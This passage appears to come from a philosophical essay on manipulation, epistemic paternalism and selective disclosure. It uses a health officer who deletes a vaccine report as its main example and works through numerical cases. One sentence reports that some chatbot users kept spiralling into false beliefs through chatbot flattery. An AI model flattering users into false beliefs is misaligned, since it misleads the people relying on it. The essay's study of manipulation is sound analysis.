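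The mother's judgment also depends on what she expects the officer to tell her. If she assumes that he would have told her about any reports of seizures, his silence reassures her. The chance of no report is 40% if the vaccine is safe and 10% if it isn't, so she raises her probability that it is safe to 98.7%. The deletion still passes, but her probability is now six points too high because she trusts him to be open with her.

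Breakey thinks rational manipulation is wrong because the listener hasn't consented to it, the speaker works around the listener's reasoning instead of engaging with it, and the listener loses some control over decisions that depend on the resulting belief. These objections apply even if the belief is accurate.

He also worries, more practically, that the listener may find the hidden fact later and stop trusting the speaker. Suppose mothers who find out about the deletion lower their estimate to 30%. If more than about 27% of them find out, the deletion increases the expected squared error. But this argument only gives the officer a reason to hide the report more carefully.

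### The case for paternalism

Breakey discusses several defenders of epistemic paternalism, which is controlling what people learn to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman's examples include courts, which often keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that such control doesn't threaten people's autonomy when true beliefs matter only as a means to something else, such as a correct verdict. Stephen John applies a similar view to climate science. He thinks the public has an unrealistically pure idea of how scientists work, so openness about normal scientific practice can make people doubt well-established results. In his view, what experts should tell the public depends on what will improve its beliefs.

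These arguments are somewhat persuasive in the mother's case. She probably cares much more about her daughter's health than about forming her own opinion of seizure reports. An objection based only on the mother's autonomy also doesn't account for the interests of the daughter, who would suffer most of the harm from a mistake and has no say in the decision.

Breakey replies to Ahlstrom-Vij that many people do value thinking things through for themselves. He accepts that jurors mainly want to reach the right verdict, but says this is why they would agree to the restrictions. He also allows that rational manipulation might be justified in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases.

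The officer must also be right about which reports are misleading. Suppose some of the reports he deletes are serious warnings that should lower the probability of safety to 20%, and that mothers who read them would put it at 10%. If more than about 16% of the deleted reports are like this, his policy increases the expected squared error. He may not notice the mistake, because nobody can correct his opinion of a report they haven't seen.

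### Forbidding falsehood and concealment

The simplest fix is to require speakers to say nothing false and hide nothing true. The officer has said nothing false, so only the ban on hiding things affects him, but that ban would also affect almost everybody else. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, analyses persuasion as a choice of which facts to disclose, and points out that some withholding is normal. An employer who asks for at most three letters of recommendation, for example, is telling applicants to leave things out. *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same problem for explanations. An honest expert simplifies, omits details and emphasises whatever will help the listener understand. A manipulator does these things too, and may only need to choose the order of the facts.

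Telling people everything can also leave them with worse beliefs. Suppose the mother starts out 50% confident that a vaccine is safe, and there are ten independent facts about it. Six should each double the odds that it is safe, and four should each halve them. Together, the facts support odds of four to one, or 80%. But she gives unfavourable facts twice their proper weight, so each of them divides her odds by four.

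| What she hears | Her odds of safety | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 64/256 | 20% |
| All but two of the unfavourable facts | 64/16 | 80% |
| Only the favourable facts | 64 | 98% |

If a speaker leaves out exactly two of the four unfavourable facts, his listener's judgment matches the benchmark. But he has to know how biased she is to leave out the right number, and if he leaves out all four, she ends up much too confident.

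Making every fact public wouldn't end the speaker's influence. Wojtowicz proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some selection of facts would raise a listener's belief above a given level. Anyone can quickly check a proposed selection, but there is no known fast way to find one in every case. He suggests that this difficulty helps explain why people accept persuasion from others even when all the information is public. The officer could therefore put the report back and still influence the mother through the other facts he brings up.

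A narrower ban would forbid hiding a fact only when the speaker hides it because it might change the listener's mind. This is close to Breakey's position, since he permits emphasis but objects to putting a fact in the fine print to hide it. But to apply this ban we would have to know the speaker's intentions, and the posterior criterion was meant to avoid that requirement.

The officer also has a better option than deletion. He could publish the report together with the number of seizures that normally occur among unvaccinated children. If this brought the mother to 90%, she would be 2.7 points from the benchmark, compared with 2.3 after the deletion. The advantage of hiding the report would shrink from 30 points to less than half a point. Tarsney similarly recommends using separate AI systems to add context to misleading statements in AI-generated content. The officer passed only because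 we compared the deletion with publishing the report on its own, so we should also compare the deletion with the best explanation he could have given.

### Explaining the method to the listener

Another repair is to require that an intervention still work after the speaker explains it. Breakey calls this kind of check a "sunlight test". The officer's deletion fails it. If he told the mother that he had deleted a true report because she would overreact, she would know about the report and have a reason to distrust him, and she might well end up below 60%.

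Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. They say an influence isn't manipulative if the speaker gives reasons he himself considers suitable, and intends to provide relevant, true information without hiding his aims. If an influence comes without stated reasons, such as the arrangement of food in a shop, they imagine what the person responsible would say if he were honest about his reasons.

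They then consider how embarrassed he would be to say it, and whether the people he influenced would feel manipulated if they heard it. A café can comfortably explain that it puts healthy food at eye level to encourage healthy eating. A supermarket would find it more awkward to admit that it sells those shelves to the highest bidder. The officer's deletion is manipulative on this account because he intends to hide relevant information. The degree of manipulation is harder to judge, because a convinced paternalist might feel no embarrassment, while the mother would probably be furious.

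The requirement that the effect survive an explanation gives sensible results in other cases. A nurse who reads the same checklist to every patient can tell them so without weakening its effect. The marquee salesman would probably lose customers if he admitted that he mentioned one wet day and one dry day to bring everybody to 50%. But the requirement can't replace the posterior criterion, because some harmful influences also meet it. Some chatbot users kept spiralling into false beliefs even after they suspected their chatbots of flattering them.

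A speaker can disclose a policy of withholding evidence without disclosing everything it hides. Jurors, for example, know that rules exclude some kinds of evidence, but not what those rules have excluded in their trial. The clinic could similarly announce that it publishes overall rates of side effects but not individual reports, because people tend to overreact to those. If a mother accepts this, she learns nothing from the absence of a report, and her belief stays at 95%, the same as after a secret deletion. A criterion based only on her belief can't distinguish the two policies, but the announced one lets her ask for the reports or look for them elsewhere. A drawback of announcing the policy is that some mothers who already distrust the clinic would assume the worst.

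### Asking for the listener's endorsement

The officer could also ask the mother whether she approves, but would have to ask about the method as well as the belief, because she could agree that 95% is reasonable and still object to how she came to hold it. David Godden, whose proposal Breakey discusses, thinks that controlling what people learn is justified only if it helps them become able to understand and endorse that control. This may justify what a teacher leaves out for young children, but Breakey doubts that a single manipulation could help an adult in this way. The mother learns nothing about seizure reports from the deletion, so she would overreact to the next one too.

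It is also unclear when to ask her. If the officer asks afterwards, her answer may depend on whether her daughter stayed well. If he asks beforehand, he has to tell her that there may be something to hide. He could survey other mothers instead, but if 70 out of 100 approved, he would still be acting against the wishes of the other 30.

Requiring endorsement for every intervention would be too strict. The landlord who was prejudiced against tenants from one country might never endorse his sister's reminding him of the ones who always paid, even though she hid nothing from him. It seems more reasonable to require endorsement only when a speaker hides evidence or conceals his method.

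### Better beliefs and a worse choice

The LessWrong post suggests that manipulation may differ from explanation only in whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. A reply to the post gives a counterexample in which someone is choosing between two options and expects the first to return 1 and the second to return 2. The true returns are 1/2 and 2/3, so she overestimates both but ranks them correctly. A speaker then shows her many true results from the second option and none from the first.

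| | First option | Second option | Her choice | Her actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True returns | 1/2 | 2/3 | | |
| Her estimates before | 1 | 2 | Second | 2/3 |
| Her estimates after | 1 | 2/3 | First | 1/2 |

The total squared error of her estimates falls from 2.03 to 0.25, but she now gets a quarter less. The reply's author thinks this should count as manipulation if the speaker did it on purpose.

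Evidence can improve her estimate before it changes her choice. In the reply, each of her estimates has a variance of 1. If single results also have a variance of 1 and the ones she sees average 2/3, her estimate for the second option after n results is (2 + 2n/3)/(n + 1). Three results improve the estimate by lowering it to exactly 1, but she switches only after a fourth.

A reviewer who had results only for the second option could cause the same switch by accident, and we probably wouldn't call him a manipulator. Because the two speakers have the same effect on her, neither the posterior criterion nor Tarsney's definitions can distinguish them. Under Tarsney's definitions, neither speaker deceives her about the second option's return. But if results for the first option are publicly available, both speakers' statements are manipulative with respect to her choice, since she would regard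 the first option as worse after seeing all the evidence.

Adding a condition on the expected loss of the listener's decision doesn't automatically solve the problem. A benchmark reasoner who treats the results as ordinary evidence also reaches estimates of 1 and 2/3 and chooses the first option. The deliberate speaker therefore passes both conditions unless the benchmark accounts for his aim. If he shows results from the second option alone only when that option is really better, a reasoner who knew this would keep choosing it. The listener's switch is then a mistake when judged against this benchmark, and the speaker fails the condition on expected loss.

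The result also depends on which belief we score. The listener's initial estimates imply a 76% chance that the second option pays more. After she learns that it pays 2/3, this falls to 37%. A reasoner who knew the speaker's aim would be certain that the second option pays more. The speaker has therefore improved her estimate of one return but made her more wrong about which option to choose, so he fails the posterior criterion if we apply it to that question.

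Asking for her consent wouldn't have protected her, because she would have been glad to see the results, even though they left her 0.167 worse off. By her own estimates, learning the second option's exact return is worth 0.083 on average, since she could switch if it turned out to be below 1. Another reply makes the general point that the expected value of information, calculated from the listener's own beliefs, is never negative, even when the speaker knows that the information will harm her.

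The speaker could undo the harm by showing her results from the first option too. Once she knows that the second option pays 2/3, three results averaging 1/2 would lower her estimate for the first to 0.625, and she would switch back to the second. Unlike the health officer, who hid a report because he thought it would lead the mother to a worse decision, this speaker withholds results because they would improve the listener's choice.
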